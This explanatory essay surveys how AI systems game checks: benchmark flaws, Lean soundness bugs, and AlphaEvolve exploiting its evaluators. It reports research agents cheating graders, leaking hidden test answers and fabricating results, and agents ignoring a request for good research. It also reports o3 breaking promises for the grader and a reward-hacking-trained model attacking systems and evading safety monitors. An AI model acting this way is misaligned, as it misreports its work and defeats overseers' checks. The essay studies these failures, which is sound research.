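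*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls successes like these "unearned passes" and warns against treating them all as reward hacking. In one case, an agent wrote working tests but put them in the wrong file. In another, which the paper does count as reward hacking, an agent knew how the answer began and invented a constant that happened to produce a matching result.

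The most thorough repair so far is SWE-Bench Pro V2, from October 2026. Dan and colleagues used AI agents to flag suspicious tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking every flag. Whenever they rewrote an instruction, another engineer who had not seen the original task had to solve the task from the new text alone. The project repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks. The agents being tested can now connect only to the model they run on, and grading takes place in a clean copy of the software.

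Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. It is a newer model than the one in Cursor's audit, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the last failures on the old version. A score this high also leaves almost no room to rank the best systems, so Dan and colleagues added a harder set, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. That set has only 51 tasks, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of roughly eight points.

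## Machine-checked proof as a gatekeeper

The hidden tests in SWE-bench sometimes passed incomplete programs and failed correct ones, because they checked only some of what a program has to do. A proof checker examines every step of a proof. If it works properly, whatever it accepts follows from the axioms, so the gap between the proxy (acceptance by the checker) and the target (a valid proof) is small.

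### How Lean checks a proof

Many recent AI proofs use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. The process has four stages:

1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem as a formal statement.
2. They write a proof, mostly with commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an equation or starts an argument by induction.
3. Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof made of very small steps.
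4. A comparatively small program, the kernel, checks each step against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

The kernel should reject the result if a tactic has a bug or an AI system writes nonsense, so it is the main piece of software that has to be right. Anyone can also export the proof and run it through a checker someone else wrote.

Persuasion doesn't work on the kernel because it has no access to the abstract, the author's reputation or the story that makes a result sound important. It also checks long proofs as thoroughly as short ones. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is too long for any referee to read, runs to 13 million lines, according to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a blog post by the security firm Trail of Bits.

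A valid proof is just as good if the model failed on ten other problems first, which is a large difference from the significance test. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had tried (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). If researchers had tested 4,000 drugs and published the 372 significant results, chance alone could explain up to 200 of them.

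This applies fully only to results that Lean has checked, and 42% of the 372 came with a complete Lean certificate. In its notes on the release, OpenAI warns that some of the others "could have issues" (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Within days the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, though repairs are normal in research mathematics.

### A theorem that says the wrong thing

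The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check that the formal statement is the one people had in mind.

Take the twin prime conjecture, a famously difficult problem, which says that infinitely many primes p have another prime at p + 2. In other words, for every number n there is a larger p such that p and p + 2 are both prime:

∀ n, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Prime(p) ∧ Prime(p + 2)

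Suppose someone writes this instead:

∀ n, ∃ p, p > n → (Prime(p) ∧ Prime(p + 2))

The arrow means "if … then", so the second statement requires only a p such that, if p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. Setting p = n satisfies this. Since n is not greater than itself, the condition is false, and an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. The one-line proof uses no facts about prime numbers, and Lean would accept it even if the theorem were named "twin_prime_conjecture".

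A mathematician who knows Lean would probably catch this mistake, because the whole statement fits on one line. Real theorems can depend on hundreds of definitions, and any of them might contain a similar slip. Some of Lean's conventions are also unusual. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. An author who overlooks this may write a statement that is much easier to prove than the one they intended.

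The remedy is for people to read the formal statements, which is far less work than reading the proofs. In an earlier OpenAI release, the model wrote a Lean certificate for each of ten problems. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, calculates that a reader can check the translation by reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. But four days after the larger October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

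### Added axioms and software bugs

A Lean user can declare any statement to be an axiom, including the theorem itself or the one step nobody can prove. The kernel then checks only that the rest follows. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and most ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard ones.

People who skip that list can be badly misled. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A Lean package called *p_ne_np* advertises a machine-verified proof that the answer is no, with "2 axioms". *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) claims the opposite. At least one of them is wrong, so a result labelled "machine-verified" can't be trusted until someone has read the statement and the axioms.

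The list also exposed a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Trail of Bits had found that Lean's compiled code and its logical definition disagreed about the result of extracting one byte at an extremely distant position in a piece of text. By the definition the result was empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results imply that an empty text is not empty, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The proof needs an option that relies on the compiler as well as the kernel, and this appears in the list as an extra axiom.

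Bugs in the kernel itself are more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof", and both the kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it. Nanoda did not share the kernel's bug, but Kumar showed that a proof can exploit one bug in the kernel and an unrelated one in the checker, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Kiran Gopinathan traced the kernel bug three days later, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, according to the post-mortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

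Kumar had done this knowingly, as part of launching a company that uses a rival checker. Anyone who reviewed the proof could spot the cheat. The LessWrong post that recounts this, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, offers a bet that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, also expects more trouble. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quotes him as saying "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

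Bugs in a proof checker's kernel make it unsafe to treat a single run of one checker as conclusive, especially if an AI system had a reason to look for such bugs. Still, they seem a much smaller problem than the weaknesses of human reviewers. Fixing a kernel bug removes it for everyone, and people can rerun old proofs on the corrected kernel to see whether any relied on the bug, whereas nobody can redo twenty years of peer review with more careful referees.

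### Looser checks and AlphaEvolve

In many mathematical problems, the goal is to find an object, such as an arrangement of points or a function, that scores as high as possible on some measure. A program can score each candidate, which is less work than formal proof, but the score is only as reliable as the program.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for such objects by evolving computer programs. A language model rewrites the programs, an evaluator runs them and scores their output, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known result in most cases and improved on several. It also exploited faults in the evaluators, which the paper calls a "cheating phenomenon".

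One kind of fault arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere in between. A person is unlikely to propose it by accident, but a search that tries thousands of functions and keeps the high scorers may well find something like it. Another loophole arose because the set-up included cheap language models that gave unreliable answers.

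Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, described a geometric case on his blog in November 2025. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The evaluator counted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place, where the differences were too small to register. Tao's remedies were to compute with exact numbers, or with intervals guaranteed to contain the true value, and to assume the worst case wherever the evaluator was uncertain, so that a near miss scores as a failure.

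The team could add further checks after the search. For one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, the team scored each construction on many large primes, so that a trick that worked for only a few would not score well. Another AI system, Deep Think, then derived a formula for the size of the sets, and the researchers compared it with the actual sizes. In one instance, a third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a Lean proof. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

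Someone still has to turn the mathematical question into a score, and *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) lists this first among the jobs left to the mathematician. Like a mis-stated theorem, the score may not match the intended question. A numerical evaluator can also be wrong about whether a candidate meets the conditions as written.

### What strong search found in 2026

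The enormous mathematical searches of 2026 have mostly produced true theorems, which suggests that optimizing against a check does not always spoil it.

OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October and had a Lean version of the proof the next day. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is roughly that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a very short time. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles two central conjectures that follow from local smoothing, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

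The other big result of that month contradicted what nearly everyone in the field believed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially, at least doubling each time you add some fixed number of variables. Hundreds of papers had assumed it to show that other problems are hard. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's system refuted the hypothesis with a proof that Lean has checked. A referee who received such a paper from an unknown author would have had good reason to suspect a mistake and might have stopped reading. A proof checker only tests whether each step follows, so neither a surprising conclusion nor persuasive writing affects whether a proof passes.

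The earlier October release covered 372 problems. By OpenAI's count, its model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. According to Leech and colleagues, the proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked highest in all of mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, so the model did not mostly solve problems by finding a single odd case that disproves a conjecture.

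These successes show that a very strong search can find real proofs when the check is strict enough that a proof is easier to find than a loophole. With AlphaEvolve's looser evaluators, the same kind of search found loopholes as well as mathematical results. The successes don't rule out that the models would exploit a hole in Lean.

### The Fields Medal winners' objection

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to the race to solve major problems with AI. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve such problems but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people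 had signed it.

Lean checks very reliably that a theorem is true, but Campbell's law still applies because, on the signatories' view, a true theorem is itself a proxy for new ideas that others can learn from. It used to be a good proxy because somebody had to think about a famous problem for years to solve it, and that thinking produced both the proof and the ideas. An AI system can now produce the proof without anyone doing that thinking. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal failure, like making careless researchers publish their data. A better proof checker would not help, because the proofs are already correct.

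Campbell's law also predicts damage to the activity being measured. The signatories fear that companies announce solutions too quickly to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work, and that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground". Problems are useful partly because people learn from failing to solve them. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but found a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later, when his teachers taught the subject.

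Two friends told Stanislav Smirnov, one of the signatories, that mathematicians were complaining like labourers replaced by an excavator. In an interview in 中国新闻周刊's *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), he changed the comparison to an archaeological dig, where an excavator is faster than workers but may smash what they would have preserved.

Gowers (2026) nevertheless refused to sign. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He counts himself among those who could take the declaration to mean that their temperament is wrong. For someone at the problem-solving end, a proved theorem is the goal itself rather than a proxy for understanding that could fail.

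Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He argues that mathematics is valuable for discovering what is true, whether or not we can understand it. Mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have never fully understood, and he sees machine-checked results as more of the same kind of tool. His employer is one of the companies in the race, but that doesn't determine whether his argument is sound.

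It seems right. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matters to everyone who built on it, even those who never follow the proof, because they now know their results have lost their support. But this doesn't answer the worry about where the next generation's ideas and training will come from. The declaration argues that worry well but offers little evidence, which is unsurprising after a few months.

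In the second reply in the same post, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan accepts that understanding is the point and asks why mathematics never rewarded it. Departments counted papers and citations long before AI could write papers. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, likewise argues that the field's economics treated its residue as its product before AI arrived. If they are right, AI has made an old case of Campbell's law much worse by making the rewarded output easy to produce.

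### How much of science could have such a check

Formal proof can settle a claim only if the claim follows from definitions and axioms. That covers mathematics, much of theoretical computer science and the mathematical parts of physics. In October OpenAI announced a proof that certain theories of the forces between particles exist as rigorous mathematics. Physicists were still reviewing the proof later that month. A proof checker could in principle verify such a proof, but no proof can establish that real particles behave as the theories describe.

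The most promising extension of machine-checked proof is to software. *Who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original. Testing still found two bugs, one in behaviour that no theorem covered and the other in the software that runs Lean programs, which the agents had not proved correct.

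In a wider class of problems, any proposed solution can be checked numerically, even when nobody knows how to find one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen for this reason, each with its own checking program. Engineering has similar tasks, such as finding a faster algorithm for a fixed calculation, but their checks are more likely to have loopholes like those AlphaEvolve exploited.

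In the migraine study, a proof checker could verify the statistician's theorem and perhaps the code that calculates the p-value. It could not verify whether patients filled in their diaries honestly, whether the team discarded an earlier trial, or whether one fewer headache day a month is worth the dizziness. Most of what can go wrong in an empirical study is like this, so in most of science a formal check can cover only part of the work, and the rest still depends on human judgment and data.

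## AI research agents and their graders

Most empirical research has nothing like a proof checker. But researchers can often turn a question into a number that a computer calculates, then have AI agents try to raise it. AI companies also use such numbers to train the agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a set of software tests, another AI model or a person. An agent that searches for a high score has therefore already been trained to do whatever scored well with earlier graders.

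### Nine agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This is a problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. It stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

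In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. A small model labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents looked for ways to train a model about eight times its size on those labels. Their score was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

score = (strong model's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (strong model's accuracy if trained on correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

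Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% with the weak teacher's labels, it has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the score is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They shared a forum and a store of code, and each began with a different vague suggestion about where to look. Without those suggestions, they all soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

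The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit to the scoring server without limit, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set a validation set. The humans also had much less working time, about 110 hours in total if they kept normal office hours.

The tests on new data are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to maths and coding, where the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and even the coding score was twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding. At least one of the agents' methods therefore worked beyond the chat data.

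A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so it is unclear how the 0.97 method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect they set the trial up badly. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started from.

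### Shortcuts nobody predicted

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem of how to learn from a weak, unreliable teacher. On the maths data, one agent found that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and picked that answer. On the coding data, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked, which is a sensible way to check a program but doesn't help solve that problem.

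Agents also exploited the scoring in two other ways. Training a model involves random choices, which a number called a seed determines. One agent trained many copies of a model with different seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server. For each of the five test questions they were least sure about, they changed only that answer and saw which version scored higher.

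The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces and tried to make the data hard to exploit, but none of them had predicted these hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed no more than about ten in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the offending entries. The hacks therefore do not invalidate the main result as long as the team caught all the important ones, which is hard to be sure of because every hack was a surprise. Testing on new data does not always expose hacks either. Wen and colleagues took their test questions from different sources than their training questions, and some of the maths and coding shortcuts still worked. The most common answer to a maths question, for example, is presumably often right whatever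 the source. Testing on a different subject was needed to distinguish general methods from shortcuts of this kind.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used a stricter set-up. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to use training to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with users who are wrong. Five agents worked on each fault, and each method had about half an hour of training on one processor.

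The score combined three to five benchmarks so that a method got zero unless it improved results on all of them. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further, hidden benchmark provided an independent check. Much as in preregistration, an agent had to write a short paper about its method before training and could not change the paper after seeing the result. Another AI model checked the code and rejected the method if the code did something different from the paper or used forbidden data.

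For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents could optimize only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. This supports Campbell's hunch that several imperfect indicators are better than one.

Chen and his co-authors also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

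After the runs, an AI monitor read the agents' records and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. A few cases fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

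The low rate is encouraging, but it counts only what the monitor caught. The monitor's final judgments came from the same model as the agents, so the monitor may share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The check for damage to the model's other abilities was too loose. All ten winning methods passed it, even though they all lowered the model's score on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise probably doesn't explain why all ten methods lowered the score. The agents had probably improved the result they were scored on while making the model somewhat worse at following instructions.

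### Arcadia Impact's runs

Researchers at Arcadia Impact examined three runs in which four to six Claude agents worked on a task, usually for about 16 hours. A run produced a couple of hundred submissions, each scored on a hidden test and posted to a leaderboard. Partway through, the researchers copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was working on.

In the first run, the agents had to teach a model sets of invented associations between concepts. Scores rose steadily, and the human researcher in charge thought that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. Questioning the agents revealed that one had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another had stopped using the practice test and was optimizing directly against the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden test was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions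 to exploit the noise. An agent could give a false account of itself, but the repeated submissions were also on record.

Another task had no good measure of success. The agents had to gather evidence for a given claim about AI safety researchers and write a blog post arguing for it, which an AI judge scored. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had found that the judge's scores were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text until it got a higher score. When the researchers intervened and asked for good research, the agents kept following their original instruction to maximize the score. Arcadia's researchers concede that giving the agents a fixed conclusion may have suggested to them that honest inquiry was not the point.

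A repeat of this run, with a different model and no intervention, went much the same way, and the human researcher dismissed it, this time overlooking some real work. After a restart, one agent stopped resubmitting rivals' posts and collected data from an online forum. It went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place.

In the most successful run, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that it would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then built harder tests of their own and used them to find a method that worked. A rerun had the same outcome. Arcadia's explanation is that the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task once they could no longer raise their score. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in how easily an agent could test its own work. An agent can check whether a behaviour survives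 training, while it has no similar test for whether a blog post is persuasive.

### METR's cheating problem

In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found AI models cheating on research-engineering tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts that OpenAI's o3 and other models cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways, for example by replacing the function that the scoring program used to measure time.

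By the following summer, cheating was frequent enough to make one of METR's main measurements unusable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release on a set of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the set has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. From the results METR estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. For this model, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which it had cheated:

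| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure can make a model look too weak, because it might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had existed. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

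The detected rate of cheating was the highest METR had seen in any public model with this set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. In documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI admits to "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

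METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious the misbehaviour was. OpenAI had monitored the model's internal use and reported incidents to METR. It had also avoided training on the model's written reasoning, which might have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR would be more worried by a future model that visibly cheated much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

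### Gaming and plain failure

An agent can also do bad research without gaming anything. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported on two models that had tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a grader who read only the write-ups would have scored them too highly. In a July 2026 study by Kirgis and co-authors, agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who posed them rejected both results. A grader that checked only whether the experiments ran might well have accepted them.

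The two problems are harder to separate in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Coding agents had to build 30 pieces of software, from a small text parser to an operating system. They could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests as reward hacking.

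One agent clearly gamed its tests. Its task was to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a machine. The agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept whatever scored highest, so it discarded the compiler for the table.

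Such exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written features that worked separately but not together. In a database program, for example, the grouping function could not find columns that another function had just added. The visible tests made this software look better than it was, but a hurried programmer might make the same mistake without thinking about the tests, so it seems better to call it a failure that the tests did not catch rather than an exploit.

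The records of an agent's actions make the distinction clearer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) scores separately whether an answer is correct and whether the agent took a forbidden shortcut to get it. In one task, which resembles ordinary research, the agent has to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the grading program and saw that it checked only for numbers in the right format and a model file. The agent then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file. Its written reasoning described this as producing a valid submission in limited time. In 72% of the exploits Thaman recorded, the model gave an explicit justification of some kind.

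### Which side a model takes

A model motivated to help its users behaves the same as one motivated to get a high score, as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which the model's behaviour changes in response. This definition covers both models that value reward for itself and models that value it as a means to something else.

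The method works as follows:

1. Choose a harmless matter of style, such as whether a program builds a list with a loop or with a compact one-line expression.
2. Train one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one-line expressions and users prefer loops.
3. Train a second copy on documents that say the reverse.
4. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks and compare how often they use each style.

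If the first copy writes more one-line expressions than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences. The documents have to show the grader's preferences conflicting with someone else's, because a model that learned only what the grader prefers might reasonably infer that users prefer it too. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise that as a test.

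Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified which of the three each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the training had not fully worked.

They then applied it to four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so none of these versions was the o3 that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the results changed little over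 the run. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, and not to every stated preference.

The researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which then turned out to be necessary to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

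| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it could have looked better on an ordinary honesty test that it recognised as a test. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership would count a broken promise as a failure, but it broke its promise because it reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept it.

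These results all come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The increase was weaker on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the researchers could not establish why. Training on invented documents may change more than the intended belief, but that would not easily explain why the effect grew during the run, and only where the grader was involved.

Other comparisons also link reward-seeking to training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks that they learned to pass by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that started from the same base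 and found exploits in 0.6% of runs for one and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning. Their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

### A model trained on 80 flawed tasks

In August 2026 Anthropic reported training a large model on 80 environments it knew to be exploitable, taken from its own training programme, to find out how bad reward hacking could get. An environment is a kind of task together with its tools and grader. Anthropic considers the result a plausible picture of what a normal training run would produce if the company had not worked hard to prevent reward hacking.

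After learning to cheat in training, the model went well beyond the cheating it had practised. In simulated tests where a score was at stake, it attacked computer systems without permission, interfered with its own grading and tried to get around safety monitoring. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. The version from before this training never made such attacks.

The model seemed well aligned where there was no clear grader or nothing to gain from misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond its task. This made its misbehaviour very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. The o3 results are similar, in that the same model could look honest or dishonest depending on what it predicted the grader would reward. The o3 run is better evidence of how real training goes, while Anthropic's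 experiment shows how far misbehaviour can spread when many graders are faulty.

After reviewing real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misalignment in models it went on to release. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

### Whether more capable models game more

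It would be convenient if gaming either disappeared or grew steadily as models improved, but different tests give different answers.

| Test | What counts as gaming | Pattern across models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing visible tests but failing hidden ones | Less in more capable models |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | Generally more in more capable models, but less in newer Claude models than in an older one |
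| Thaman | Taking a shortcut that the logs reveal | From 0% to 13.9%, depending heavily on how the developer trained the model |
| METR | Exploiting bugs or breaking a task's rules | Highest in GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in June 2026 |

The result from Zhao and colleagues seems the most encouraging, but it may mainly show that better models write better software, since most of their gap consists of software that doesn't quite work. The gap also grew with task size. Among the worst 10% of runs, it rose about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Developers give more capable models longer tasks, which could cancel out some of the improvement.

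Zhong and colleagues isolate the willingness to cheat more cleanly. They altered the tests in two existing benchmarks so that no program could both pass them and follow the written instructions. They told the models to put the instructions first, so any pass counts as cheating. On realistic software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks in one version and 76% in another, where the researchers had changed a single expected result. With the same kind of change, it cheated on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

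Difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Several models in Thaman's study almost never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more often on harder versions. He suggests that their training suppresses cheating only when they can solve the task honestly. If that is right, a developer could make a model look well behaved by testing it on tasks it can solve. Researchers, however, mostly want help with harder tasks.

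The cheating rates can't be combined into a single trend. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out that they depend on the task and the software around the model, and don't separate the effects of a model's size from those of its training or instructions. For example, a model that could read the tests had a chance to cheat that another model may never have had.

### Better environments

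Closing a loophole is the most direct remedy, and it often works. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 found a folder of precomputed answers that the grader used, and copied them. After he made the folder inaccessible, the same agent solved the task legitimately. Simple changes of this kind cut exploits by 88% overall without reducing the number of tasks solved.

Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered the models' performance on the original, solvable tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests preserved their performance on those tasks, and models that had cheated mostly by editing tests cheated much less. Other tricks still worked, such as writing a program that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

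Instructions can also make a large difference. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of impossible puzzles with a loose prompt, but on only 1% with a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The strict prompt was less effective for o3, which still cheated on 33%. On the larger software tasks, the strict prompt only reduced GPT-5's cheating from 66% to 54%.

Another change let the models flag a faulty task for human attention and stop. GPT-5's cheating rate on those larger tasks then fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This option makes an honest failure an acceptable result, as in a Registered Report, so the agent has less reason to fake a solution.

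More thorough tests have had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests of how features worked together, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 to 9 points for a database program but rose by 25 points for the compiler. The extra tests helped when the agent could do the work but had lacked the right feedback, and not when the work was too hard for it. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either, and the worst cases often got worse.

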